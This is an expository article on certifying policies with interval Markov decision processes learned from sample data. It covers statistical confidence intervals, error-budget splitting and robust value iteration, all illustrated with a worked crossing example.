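# Certifying policies with interval Markov decision processes learned from data

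## What is an interval Markov decision process, and what does it certify?

An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound instead of an exact value. Engineers and computer scientists use IMDPs when they have only a limited number of observations of a system, as is often the case with robots, cyber-physical systems and chemical reactions. From the bounds, they can compute a minimum probability that the system meets a requirement, which holds for any true values within the bounds. If the bounds are correct with a known confidence, say 95%, this minimum holds with the same confidence.

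### Policies, requirements and an example

The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. At each step, a rule called a policy chooses an action based on the current state or the history so far, and the next state is drawn at random from the corresponding distribution. Once the policy is fixed, only these draws are uncertain, so every requirement on a run of the system has a definite probability of being met.

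Modellers label states, for example as "goal" or "crash", and use these labels to state requirements. A reach-avoid property requires the system to reach a goal state without first entering a forbidden one. Requirements such as "visit the charging station infinitely often" need a temporal logic, a formal language for describing whole runs. The claim to certify includes a probability threshold, for example that from state s, this policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9. *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2015) gives a typical problem of finding the initial states from which the system will, with probability 0.95 or greater, eventually reach a goal without visiting a bad state.

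Here is a small case. In state s a policy always plays the action "cross". An engineer decides beforehand to try it 1,000 times and records 700 arrivals at the goal, 250 stays in s and 50 crashes. Arrival and crash both end the run. Write V for the probability of reaching the goal from s, and put the observed frequencies in place of the unknown probabilities:

V = 0.70 · 1 + 0.25 · V + 0.05 · 0, so V = 0.70 / 0.75 ≈ 0.933.

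A stay costs only time, so it drops out of the result. Of the 750 tries that led anywhere, 700 led to the goal.

The estimate of 0.933 does not certify that the real system's value is above 0.9. It is the exact value of an MDP whose probabilities equal the observed frequencies, and the real system's probabilities are almost certainly slightly different. Over many batches of 1,000 tries, the estimates would scatter around the true value, with roughly half above it, so reporting the estimate as a lower bound would be wrong about half the time. The estimate also doesn't reflect the amount of data behind it, since 14 arrivals, 5 stays and 1 crash in 20 tries would give 0.933 too.

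In operations research, Iyengar (2002) observed in *Robust dynamic programming* that practitioners ignored statistical errors and computed the optimal policy as if the estimated probabilities were true. That policy is quite sensitive to the probabilities, and its performance can degrade badly when they are wrong. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, called estimation errors a limiting factor in applying MDPs to real problems.

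More data shrinks the error but never removes it. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a die that shows the same face in each of a million rolls. The die could still be fair, with a tiny but positive probability. The strongest guarantee possible is therefore "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that with probability at least 1 − δ the true value lies in the reported interval, whose width is at most a stated precision. In the crossing example, δ is 0.05.

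### From one model to a set of models

An IMDP keeps the states, actions and labels of an MDP and replaces the transition probabilities with two functions. For a state s, an action a and a next state s′, L(s, a, s′) is the lower bound and U(s, a, s′) the upper bound, with 0 ≤ L ≤ U ≤ 1. The definition in Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, adds a condition for every state and action, with both sums running over the next states s′:

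Σ L(s, a, s′) ≤ 1 ≤ Σ U(s, a, s′).

For each state s and action a, the lower bounds L(s, a, s′) must sum to at most 1 over all s′, and the upper bounds U(s, a, s′) must sum to at least 1. Otherwise, no choice of probabilities inside the intervals could add up to 1. A distribution p is feasible for s and a if it sums to 1 and L(s, a, s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ U(s, a, s′) for every s′. The IMDP contains exactly those MDPs whose distributions are feasible at every state and action. If L equals U everywhere, it contains a single MDP. IMDPs are a special case of robust MDPs, whose uncertainty sets (the sets of allowed transition distributions) can have other shapes.

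For the crossing, a standard statistical inequality with δ split evenly among the three transitions puts a half-width of about 0.049 around each frequency.

| Next state | Count | Frequency | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| goal | 700 | 0.70 | 0.651 to 0.749 |
| s (stay) | 250 | 0.25 | 0.201 to 0.299 |
| crash | 50 | 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.099 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.853 and the upper bounds to 1.147, so the condition holds.

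A cautious analysis judges the policy by the worst of the infinitely many MDPs in this set. The literature calls the imagined adversary that picks this MDP "nature". The robust value of a policy is the probability of satisfying the property when nature chooses the transition probabilities within the intervals that are worst for the policy. Here the value is V = g / (g + c), where g is the probability of reaching the goal in one try and c is the probability of crashing. It is lowest when g is as small as possible and c is as large as possible. The intervals allow g = 0.651 and c = 0.099 together, because the remaining 0.25 is well inside the interval for staying. The robust value is therefore 0.651 / 0.75 = 0.868. With the probabilities most favorable to the policy, the value is just under 0.999. Larger models need an algorithm to compute the robust value, but its definition is the same.

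Lahijanian and colleagues distinguish two readings of a model with interval probabilities. In the first, the model is a family of ordinary Markov models, and nature picks one member once and for all. In the second, nature may pick a new distribution at every visit to a state. A real system with fixed but unknown probabilities fits the first reading. The second gives nature more options, so it can only lower the robust value, which remains a valid lower bound for such a system. The two readings often give the same value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, cites Iyengar's result that the values are equal if the policy and nature both choose based only on the current state, and nature's options at one state and action do not depend on its choices elsewhere. Interval models meet the second condition.

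### Why the robust value is a guarantee

Let M* be the true MDP, 𝓜 the set of MDPs in the learned IMDP, and v(M, π) the probability that policy π satisfies the property in M. The robust value is r(π) = inf v(M, π), taken over all M in 𝓜. Suppose the intervals jointly contain the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ. Then:

1. If M* is in 𝓜, then r(π) ≤ v(M*, π), since an infimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any member.
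2. M* is in 𝓜 with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. So r(π) ≤ v(M*, π) with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first line is pure logic, and only the second involves statistics. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) states the second line as a proposition and calls it a standard result. For the crossing, we conclude with 95% confidence that the policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.868.

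In that sentence, 0.868 refers to future runs of the system, while 95% refers to the experiment that produced the intervals. If many engineers each made their own 1,000 tries on the same system and built intervals from them, at least 95% of the engineers would get a set that contains M*. An engineer cannot tell from the result whether their own set contains it.

π does not appear in line 2, so if M* is in 𝓜, the bound holds for every policy at once, including one chosen after studying the data. In ordinary testing, by contrast, if a team scores a hundred policies on test runs and reports the best score, that score will tend to be too high, because it is partly due to luck. The winner's robust value needs no correction for this selection.

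The lower bound can also hold when the set does not contain the true probabilities. Suppose the true crash probability were 0.0005, below the interval in the table. The statement "at least 0.868" would still be correct, provided the goal probability was anywhere near its estimate. The real confidence in the lower bound is therefore usually higher than 1 − δ, sometimes much higher.

Replacing the infimum with a supremum gives an upper bound by the same argument. Both bounds rest on the same event, so they hold together with probability 1 − δ, and adding the second does not lower the confidence. For the crossing, they give an interval from 0.868 to just under 0.999. Its width is 0.13, compared with about 0.098 for the intervals on single transitions. Meggendorfer and colleagues warn of this difference in precision when they distinguish learning a model from learning the value of a property.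 Even when every transition probability is precise to within ε, the value can still be less precise than ε. Conversely, a good bound on the value may not require a good estimate of every transition.

### One policy, the best policy, and three verdicts

Certifying a policy means computing r(π) for a given π, such as a trained controller. Synthesis means searching for the policy with the largest r(π). Bahmani and colleagues call r(π) the guaranteed probability and its supremum over all policies the achievable probability. In the control literature, Lahijanian and colleagues use "verification" for a third problem, checking whether a specification holds under every policy. Both the policy and nature are then treated as adversarial.

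The policy with the best worst case need not be the best policy. Suppose s has a second action, "detour", which leads to either goal or crash, and all 20 tries of it reached the goal. Its estimated success probability is 1.0, against 0.933 for "cross". But with so few tries, and with δ now split over five transitions, the true probability could be as low as 0.64, while "cross" still guarantees 0.865. Robust synthesis therefore chooses "cross". If "detour" in fact always succeeds, "cross" is the worse choice, though its guarantee remains valid. More tries of "detour" would settle which action is better.

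Comparing the two bounds with a threshold gives one of three verdicts. Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*, sort states in this way. For a claim of the form "with probability at least t":

- proved, if the lower bound is at least t;
- refuted, if the upper bound is below t;
- undecided, if t lies between them.

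For the crossing, the claim "at least 0.85" is proved, "at least 0.999" is refuted, and "at least 0.9", which the engineer cared about, is undecided. Refuting the claim that some policy achieves t requires showing that every policy falls short of t, even under the most favorable transition probabilities the intervals allow.

Dutreix and Coogan compute intervals from known dynamics. These intervals are certain to contain the true transition probabilities, so a "yes" or "no" answer is also certain to hold for the real system. When the intervals are learned from data, either answer holds with confidence 1 − δ.

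The engineer's data are good enough to support 0.9, even though the IMDP's bounds leave the question undecided. Of the 750 tries that left s, 700 succeeded, and a textbook confidence bound on that fraction puts the success probability above 0.91 at the same 95% confidence. The IMDP's bounds are looser because it treats the three transition probabilities separately and allows two of them to reach their extremes at once. The simpler calculation works because this system has a single decision point, whereas the interval method applies unchanged to thousands of states and to policies that nobody has yet run.

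### What one can sample, and what one must already know

How much it takes to obtain such a certificate depends on what access one has to the system. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, classify access by how one obtains samples and, independently, by what one knows about the transitions beforehand.

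The least restrictive form of sampling access lets the experimenter start in any state and try any action there, as a simulator often allows. A more realistic form allows only runs from the initial state, with a free choice of actions along the way and a reset at the end. States that these runs seldom reach then yield few samples, even if they are important. In the most restrictive form, the experimenter has only a fixed data set of past transitions. The bounds computed from it are still correct with the stated confidence, but they may be far apart. To guarantee a given precision, the experimenter would need further batches from a source that keeps trying every transition.

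Verification traditionally assumed a white box, an MDP whose probabilities are all known. In a grey box, one knows the support, which is the set of next states that have positive probability for a given state and action, but not the probabilities themselves. The crossing example is a grey box if the engineer knows that "cross" can lead only to the goal, back to s, or to a crash. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) assumes slightly less, only the number of possible next states. In a black box, the support is unknown too, and methods usually assume instead a lower bound p_min on all nonzero transition probabilities in the system.

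Kueffner and colleagues conclude that without knowing the support or a p_min, PAC guarantees for properties with no time limit are impossible in general, because one overlooked transition of tiny probability can change the value from 0 to 1. For example, the probability that repeated tosses of a coin will ever produce heads is 1 if heads has any positive chance and 0 if it has none, and no finite run of tails is enough to distinguish these cases. If p_min is known and not too small, overlooking a transition soon becomes unlikely as samples accumulate. With p_min = 0.01, the chance that 1,000 tries of "cross" miss a particular possible outcome is at most 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

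Which assumption is easier to justify depends on the application. Ashok and colleagues point out that chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, which yield a p_min. When the probabilities depend on unknown error rates, a lower bound is hard to justify, but an engineer may well know which errors can happen.

Every setting also requires the experimenter to know which actions are available in the states the samples visit, and to see which state the system is in. A single unseen action could completely change the best achievable value, though it does not affect the value of a fixed policy that never takes it. If the state is partly hidden, counts per state are not available and these methods do not apply.

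### Origins

Probability intervals were first used in the theory of probabilistic systems to write specifications, and were not estimated from data. Jonsson and Larsen (1991), in *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, labelled transitions with sets of allowed probabilities, so that a specification described every process a designer would accept. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, added actions and rewards. They defined their model as the set of exact MDPs within given bounds and showed how to compute, for any policy, an interval that contains the policy's value in every MDP in the set. Later work usually cites the journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000). Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the methods to the problem of reaching a set of states.

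Operations researchers reached the same idea while dealing with estimation error. Iyengar reports that Satia and Lave had already restricted the transition matrix to a prescribed set in 1973, but without explaining where the set should come from. Iyengar (2005, the journal version of the 2002 report) and Nilim and El Ghaoui derived the set from statistical confidence regions and showed that, for suitable regions, planning against the worst case takes little more computation than ordinary planning. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) set out the sequence of steps used with learned IMDPs today: observe a history, derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then find the policy with the best worst case over that region.

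Practical PAC guarantees took longer to develop for temporal properties without a time limit. Ashok and colleagues wrote in 2019 that earlier methods would have to run for longer than the age of the universe, even on systems with a handful of states. Their algorithm, which estimates each transition probability and splits the permitted error among the transitions, often reached reasonably precise results within minutes.

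## How do transition counts become intervals that hold together?

For each state and action, the experimenter has the number of tries N and, for each next state, the number k of tries that ended there. In an MDP the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the tries are independent draws from one distribution. For any one next state, each try either ends there or does not, like the toss of a biased coin. In the crossing example, each try ends in "crash" with an unknown probability p, and 50 of the 1,000 tries did.

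A confidence interval is a rule that turns N and k into a range for p. Its coverage is the probability, over repeated experiments, that the range contains p. Because p is unknown, a certificate needs coverage of at least 1 − δ_T for every possible p, where δ_T is the part of the error budget δ assigned to this transition. The experimenter must also fix N before the first try. Computing an interval after every batch and stopping when one looks narrow enough creates several chances of error, and an ordinary interval accounts for only one. Counting visits along whole runs raises a related problem because N is then random.

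### Hoeffding's inequality

Write p̂ = k/N for the observed frequency. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that p̂ exceeds p by c or more:

P(p̂ − p ≥ c) ≤ exp(−2Nc²).

To prove the bound, let λ > 0. The event p̂ − p ≥ c is the same as exp(λN(p̂ − p)) ≥ exp(λNc), so by Markov's inequality its probability is at most the mean of exp(λN(p̂ − p)) divided by exp(λNc). The tosses are independent, so this mean is a product of N equal factors, one per toss. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), which holds for any variable between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(Nλ²/8 − λNc), which is smallest at λ = 4c, where it equals exp(−2Nc²).

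The same bound holds for a frequency that is too low, so the probability of an error of c or more in either direction is at most 2·exp(−2Nc²). Setting this equal to δ_T and solving for c gives the half-width:

c = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) ).

The interval runs from p̂ − c to p̂ + c, cut off at 0 and 1. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) traces this bound for coin tosses to Okamoto in 1959. It is commonly named after Hoeffding, whose later inequality covers bounded variables in general.

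The formula for c uses neither k nor p̂, so an outcome seen 50 times in 1,000 tries gets the same half-width as one seen 500 times. The engineer can therefore compute c before collecting any data, which is convenient for planning, but the formula also wastes information.

### Splitting the error budget

The guarantee in the previous section requires all the intervals to be correct at once. Suppose the engineer built each of the three crossing intervals at 95% confidence. Each could be wrong with probability 0.05, so the probability that at least one is wrong could be as high as 0.15. This follows from the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events depend on one another. The three counts here are dependent because they add up to 1,000, so every extra arrival at the goal means one fewer stay or crash.

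To keep the total at δ, the standard method gives each transition δ_T = δ/|T|, where |T| is the number of transitions with an uncertain probability. For the crossing, δ_T = 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167. Then ln(2/δ_T) = ln 120 ≈ 4.79 and c = √(4.79/2000) ≈ 0.0489, which produces the intervals already given.

Large models need the split. With 1,000 transitions and a 95% interval for each, about 50 intervals could miss the true probability on average, and the learned set would almost never contain the true MDP. Splitting widens the intervals only mildly, because δ_T enters only through a logarithm. If the crossing were part of a model with 10,000 transitions, its half-width after 1,000 tries would grow from 0.049 to 0.080.

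The error rate has to be divided by the number of uncertain transitions inside that logarithm. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* now gives the formula correctly, and a footnote warns that the published version contained an error here. The paper uses γ for the error rate and δ for the half-width, which matters when comparing it with other texts. Dividing the half-width by the number of transitions instead would give 0.0429/3 = 0.0143 for the crossing. An interval that narrow would fail to contain a true goal probability of 0.7 about a third of the time.

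The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to δ and the engineer fixes them before seeing the data. But unequal shares gain little here, since giving half of the budget to the crash would shrink its half-width only from 0.049 to 0.047.

Independence allows another small improvement. If the engineer fixes the number of tries for each state-action pair in advance, the batches for different pairs are independent, and the probability that all pairs are correct is the product of their separate probabilities. With m pairs, each then needs a confidence of (1 − δ)^(1/m), slightly less than the 1 − δ/m that the union bound requires. For "cross" and "detour" together, each action could have an error probability of 0.02532 instead of 0.025. Even with unlimited pairs, this increase at δ = 0.05 never exceeds 2.6%, and the effect on sample counts is smaller still because they depend on the logarithm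 of the error probability. Meggendorfer and colleagues measured a reduction of about 1% in the number of samples on their benchmarks. (Their lemma, as printed, gives (1 − δ)^(1/m) as a bound on the joint probability, but it is the confidence that each pair needs.) The counts within a single pair are still dependent, so the union bound over its next states remains.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

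Hoeffding's inequality holds for any variable between 0 and 1, including one that varies as much as a fair coin. Over 1,000 tosses, the frequency of heads has a standard deviation of 0.016 for a fair coin, but only 0.007 for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. An interval computed from the exact distribution of the count can therefore be narrower than Hoeffding's.

Clopper and Pearson published such an interval in 1934. To find the lower end, they asked how small p could be before a count as high as k became too surprising. The lower end is the p at which k or more successes in N tries have probability exactly δ_T/2. The upper end is the p at which k or fewer successes have that probability. If k = 0 the lower end is 0, and if k = N the upper end is 1. Statistical software computes both ends directly as quantiles of the beta distribution:

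lower end = B(δ_T/2; k, N − k + 1), upper end = B(1 − δ_T/2; k + 1, N − k),

where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a Beta(a, b) variable falls with probability q.

This construction gives an interval that contains the true p with probability at least 1 − δ_T, whatever p is. The true p can lie below the lower end only if the count is so high that the chance of a count at least that high was at most δ_T/2. The same bound holds at the upper end, so the interval misses p with probability at most δ_T. Statisticians often call this interval "exact", although its coverage is usually somewhat above 1 − δ_T, because counts are whole numbers and the probability of a miss rarely equals δ_T exactly.

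For the crossing, with the same data and the same δ_T = 0.0167, the two methods compare as follows.

| Next state | Frequency | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| goal | 0.70 | 0.651 to 0.749 | 0.664 to 0.734 |
| s (stay) | 0.25 | 0.201 to 0.299 | 0.218 to 0.284 |
| crash | 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.099 | 0.035 to 0.069 |

The crash interval shrinks to about a third of its width, from 0.098 to 0.034. The engineer would need more than 8,000 tries to get an interval that narrow from Hoeffding's inequality. The difference between the two methods is larger for rarer events. If there had been no crashes, the upper end would be 0.0048 with Clopper-Pearson and 0.049 with Hoeffding.

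The lowest goal probability is now 0.664 and the highest crash probability is 0.069, and the remaining 0.267 fits inside the interval for staying. The robust value rises from 0.868 to 0.664/0.733 ≈ 0.906, which proves the claim "at least 0.9" from the same 1,000 tries that left it undecided with the Hoeffding intervals. A proof with Hoeffding's inequality would need about 3,830 tries at the same frequencies. The upper bound also falls, from just under 0.999 to 0.955. The direct calculation on the 750 tries that left s gave a lower bound just above 0.91, so most of the looseness in the earlier bound came from Hoeffding's inequality and only a little from treating the three probabilities separately.

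The engineer loses nothing by switching to Clopper-Pearson intervals. For a given N, k and δ_T, the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval, because it uses the exact tail probabilities that Hoeffding's inequality bounds from above. Meggendorfer and colleagues also proved that an interval method from the scenario approach, common in work on continuous systems, is a wider version of Clopper-Pearson.

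### Why the Wald and Wilson intervals do not qualify

The best-known textbook interval, due to Wald, replaces the exact distribution of the count with a normal curve:

p̂ ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/N ),

where z is the 1 − δ_T/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution, 2.39 for the crossing. It estimates the spread from p̂, which fails badly for rare events. Suppose the true crash probability is 0.001. With probability 0.37 the engineer sees no crash in 1,000 tries, and the Wald interval is then the single point 0. So it misses at least 37% of the time, against a permitted 1.7%, and it does so in the dangerous direction, by ruling out crashes altogether.

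Wilson's score interval, from 1927, calculates the spread separately for each candidate p and keeps every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ z·√( p(1 − p)/N ). This fixes the case of zero crashes, but the interval still relies on the normal approximation. After a single crash in 1,000 tries, its lower end is about 0.00013. If the true crash probability is just below that, about 12% of experiments have at least one crash, and all of their intervals exclude the true probability.

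Wilson's interval reaches its nominal coverage when averaged over all values of p. Budde and colleagues explain that this is not enough for verification, because the system has one particular p and coverage may be poor at that value. They reject the Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals for the same reason. They also found that many statistical model checking tools, which estimate probabilities from random simulations, use unsound intervals of this kind.

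Sources disagree about whether Wilson's interval with a continuity correction is sound. The correction widens the interval by allowing an extra half count, 1/(2N), between p̂ and p, to compensate for approximating whole-number counts with a continuous distribution. In their text revised in April 2025, Meggendorfer and colleagues include a theorem that this interval guarantees coverage of 1 − δ_T for every p, as Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson do. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three of those authors, list it as unsound because its coverage falls short for high confidence levels and for p close to 0 or 1.

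The crossing shows the theorem is wrong. With the correction, the lower end after one crash in 1,000 tries is about 0.0000373. If the true crash probability is 0.000037, 3.6% of experiments produce at least one crash, so the interval misses the true probability more than twice as often as δ_T allows. The Clopper-Pearson lower end after one crash is 0.0000084, which is low enough to keep the error within that limit.

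This error leaves the lower bound on the probability of success valid when a rare transition leads to a crash, but it could make that bound too high when the transition leads to the goal. Clopper-Pearson intervals avoid this problem, and Budde and colleagues recommend them.

Several other intervals are impractical or guarantee something else. The Blyth-Still-Casella and Wang intervals are sound and, in a specific sense, the shortest possible, but they are hard to implement and slow to compute. Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities use the variance, which for a coin is p(1 − p) and is unknown because p is unknown. Substituting its maximum, 1/4, gives wider intervals than Hoeffding's inequality at any useful confidence level. Jeffreys's interval is Bayesian, so its guarantee depends on a prior distribution for p, which is hard to justify when the engineer knows only the system's possible next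 states.

### How many samples each method needs

Meggendorfer and colleagues compared the methods by asking how many tries guarantee an interval of width at most w, whatever the data turn out to be. For all three of their candidates the widest interval occurs when p̂ = 1/2, so it is enough to examine that case. With Hoeffding's inequality, the required number is

N = 2·ln(2/δ_T) / w².

They say the number of samples grows "exponentially in the precision", but in their formula it grows with the square of 1/w, where w is the interval width. Halving the width takes four times as many samples. Each additional decimal place takes a hundred times as many, so the growth is exponential only in the number of decimal places.

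They also derive a closed formula for the corrected Wilson interval. The table shows the results of both formulas for one transition, rounded to three figures. At widths this small, Clopper-Pearson needs almost the same number of tries as corrected Wilson.

| δ_T | Width w | Hoeffding | Wilson, corrected | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 599 | 288 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 59,900 | 27,300 | 2.2 |
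| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1,520 | 1,090 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 152,000 | 108,000 | 1.4 |

The ratio depends on δ_T but hardly on the width. As w goes to 0, the ratio tends to 2·ln(2/δ_T)/z², which falls towards 1 as δ_T shrinks. Far out in the tails, the normal curve and Hoeffding's bound fall off at nearly the same rate, so the more careful method has a smaller advantage.

Splitting the budget across more transitions makes δ_T smaller, so large models benefit least from Clopper-Pearson. Meggendorfer and colleagues calculated the savings on models from a standard benchmark suite and on a Mars rover model, with a total δ of 0.1 and precisions from 0.0001 to 0.1. Clopper-Pearson reduced the required samples by a factor of 1.44 on a model with 52 transitions and by 1.20 on one with about 299,000. The average factor was 1.28, or roughly 22% fewer samples.

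These figures understate the advantage on real data, because they assume a frequency of 1/2 for every transition. A model of a reasonably reliable system contains many failures with frequencies of a few percent or less. For those transitions the savings are closer to those for the crash interval, where the unrefined method would need eight times as many samples to match the width of the Clopper-Pearson interval. Of the two refined methods, corrected Wilson needs slightly fewer samples in the worst case when w is large, while Clopper-Pearson needs fewer at p̂ = 1/10. Given Wilson's coverage problem, there is little reason to prefer it.

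### One region for the whole distribution

When each transition probability has its own interval, the requirement that the probabilities for one action add up to 1 applies only when nature picks a distribution. Alternatively, one confidence region can be built around the whole observed distribution. Two reinforcement-learning algorithms, UCRL2 and MBIE, use an L1 ball, which contains every distribution within a given L1 distance of the observed one. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences of their probabilities. The resulting model is a robust MDP but no longer an interval MDP.

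Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 how large the ball must be. With m possible next states and an error budget δ for the state-action pair, the radius is

√( 2·ln((2^m − 2)/δ) / N ).

The term 2^m − 2 comes from another union bound. Half the L1 distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of next states. There are 2^m − 2 such sets, excluding the empty set and the full set. Applying Hoeffding's one-sided inequality to each set and adding up the error probabilities gives the radius.

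For the crossing, m = 3, and the six sets are the three single states and their complements. An upper bound on the probability of the complement of "crash" gives a lower bound on the probability of "crash", and vice versa, so the six one-sided bounds are equivalent to the three Hoeffding intervals. The ball has radius 0.0979, exactly twice the half-width c, and contains the same distributions as the intervals. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that with two next states, the ball likewise reduces to a single Hoeffding interval.

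The two regions differ once an action has four or more next states. For an action with ten next states, each seen 100 times in 1,000 tries, and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding half-width is 0.055, while the ball lets any single probability be off by as much as 0.070. The intervals therefore bound each probability more tightly, but the ball can still give a better bound on a policy's value. If five of the next states are good for the policy and five are bad, nature can lower all five good probabilities by 0.055 within the Hoeffding intervals and raise the five bad ones by the same amount, moving 0.27 of the probability from good to bad. Clopper-Pearson intervals reduce this to about 0.12, but the ball permits only 0.070.

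Meggendorfer and colleagues nevertheless chose separate intervals. The radius of the ball grows with the number of next states, and engineers can often rewrite a model so that each action has only two. The ball then has no advantage over Hoeffding, and Clopper-Pearson beats both. The team also wanted precise estimates of the individual probabilities, which the ball does not provide.

Kueffner and colleagues have since developed a region that avoids dividing the budget among next states. It contains every distribution not yet rejected by a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well different distributions explain the data. They designed the test for data that keep arriving, which are harder to handle than a sample of fixed size. Even so, in their experiments on single distributions, the region sometimes bounded the value more tightly than Clopper-Pearson intervals that had to be correct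 at only one sample size.

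## How is the worst case over all consistent models computed?

The robust value of the crossing was easy to find because only one state is uncertain, and the worst case there clearly has as few arrivals and as many crashes as the intervals allow. In a model with thousands of states, the worst probabilities in one state depend on the values of the next states under the policy, which in turn depend on the worst probabilities there. Solvers handle this circularity with an equation that relates the value of each state to the values of its possible next states.

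### The robust Bellman equation

For a reach-avoid property, let V(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal from s that any policy can guarantee against nature. V is 1 in goal states and 0 in forbidden ones, because the outcome is settled there. It is also 0 wherever no path leads to the goal, and a search of the transition graph finds those states. In every other state,

V(s) = max over a of min over p of Σ p(s′) · V(s′),

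where a ranges over the actions available in s, p over the feasible distributions for s and a, and the sum runs over the next states s′. This is the robust Bellman equation. For each action, nature picks the distribution with the lowest average value of the next state, and the policy then picks the action whose lowest average is highest. To certify a given policy, drop the maximum and use the action that the policy plays.

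The equation can have several solutions, and the robust value is the smallest of them. The graph search also requires every feasible distribution to give positive probability to the same transitions, as the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* points out. This holds when the interval for every possible transition has a lower bound above zero. The Hoeffding interval for "crash" barely meets this condition, with a lower bound of 0.001. Transitions that might not exist need separate treatment.

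### Solving nature's problem by sorting

Take one state and one action, and hold the values of the next states fixed. Nature can then find its worst distribution in three steps:

1. Sort the next states from lowest value to highest.
2. Give each next state its lower bound, and call the probability still left over the budget.
3. Go down the list and raise each probability to its upper bound until the budget runs out. The last state to receive anything may get only part of its range.

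In the crossing, "crash" has value 0, the goal has value 1 and s has a value between them, so the order is crash, s, goal. The budget is 0.147 with the Hoeffding intervals and 0.083 with the Clopper-Pearson intervals.

| Next state, worst first | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| crash | 0.001 + 0.098 = 0.099 | 0.035 + 0.034 = 0.069 |
| s (stay) | 0.201 + 0.049 = 0.250 | 0.218 + 0.049 = 0.267 |
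| goal | 0.651 + 0 = 0.651 | 0.664 + 0 = 0.664 |

The Bellman equation becomes V = 0.651 + 0.250 · V with the Hoeffding intervals and V = 0.664 + 0.267 · V with the Clopper-Pearson intervals. Solving them gives the robust values already found, 0.868, which is below the engineer's threshold of 0.9, and 0.906, which is above it. Sorting in the opposite order gives the best-case values, 0.999 with Hoeffding and 0.955 with Clopper-Pearson.

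The three steps find the minimum because any other feasible distribution can be changed to lower the average, apart from ties between states of equal value. Such a distribution gives some next state more than its lower bound while a state of lower value is still below its upper bound. Moving a little probability from the better state to the worse one lowers the average and keeps the distribution feasible.

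Sorting avoids listing the corners of the feasible set, which are the distributions in it that are not mixtures of others. The lowest average always occurs at a corner, so checking every corner would also find it, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states. The Hoeffding set for the crossing has six. Bahmani and colleagues give a family of examples with 2k + 1 next states and (2k + 1) · C(2k, k) corners, where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 2k. This count requires every interval to run from 1/(4k + 2) to 3/(4k + 2). (They print 2k + 2 in the denominators, but the probabilities at their corners would then add up to almost 2.) With k = 10, an action has 21 next states and 3,879,876 corners. After the 21 states are sorted, the ten worst get their upper bounds, the eleventh gets half of its range, and the other ten keep their lower bounds,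 which gives the right corner directly.

For n next states, sorting takes on the order of n log n operations. A general linear-programming solver could find the same distribution, but *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives its running time as about n^3.5 multiplied by the number of bits in the input. The difference matters because an interval MDP solver repeats this step for every state and action, often thousands of times.

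### Rectangularity and the single worst model

The sorting method handles each state-action pair separately, which is possible because the intervals for one pair do not constrain the probabilities for any other. This property, called (s, a)-rectangularity, means that the set of allowed models contains every combination of feasible distributions for the individual pairs.

In practice, the unknown transition probabilities of different states are often linked. A wet floor that makes a robot slip in one corridor probably makes it slip in the next one too, but an IMDP also includes models in which one corridor is slippery and the next is dry, and one of these may be the worst for the policy. Because ignoring the link only adds models to the set, the robust value remains a valid lower bound, but it may be needlessly low.

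*Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows how much such a link can matter. Two actions each earn a reward of 50 or 100. An unknown number x between 0.1 and 0.9 is the probability of the low reward under the first action and of the high reward under the second. If x can take its worst value for each action separately, either action earns only 55 on average. If x must be the same for both, choosing between them with a fair coin earns 75 on average, whatever x is. But when the links between states can be arbitrary, even evaluating one policy is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

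Nature could also change the probabilities from one visit to the next, but for reach-avoid properties this does not lower the worst case. Take a policy that depends only on the current state, and let V be its robust value. V(s) is the minimum, over all feasible distributions, of the average value of the state that follows s. So whatever distribution nature picks on each visit, the average value of the state the system is in never falls below its starting level. With probability 1, a run eventually ends at the goal, which has value 1, or in a state with value 0. The average value then equals the probability of having reached the goal, so for runs that start in s, that probability is at least V(s).

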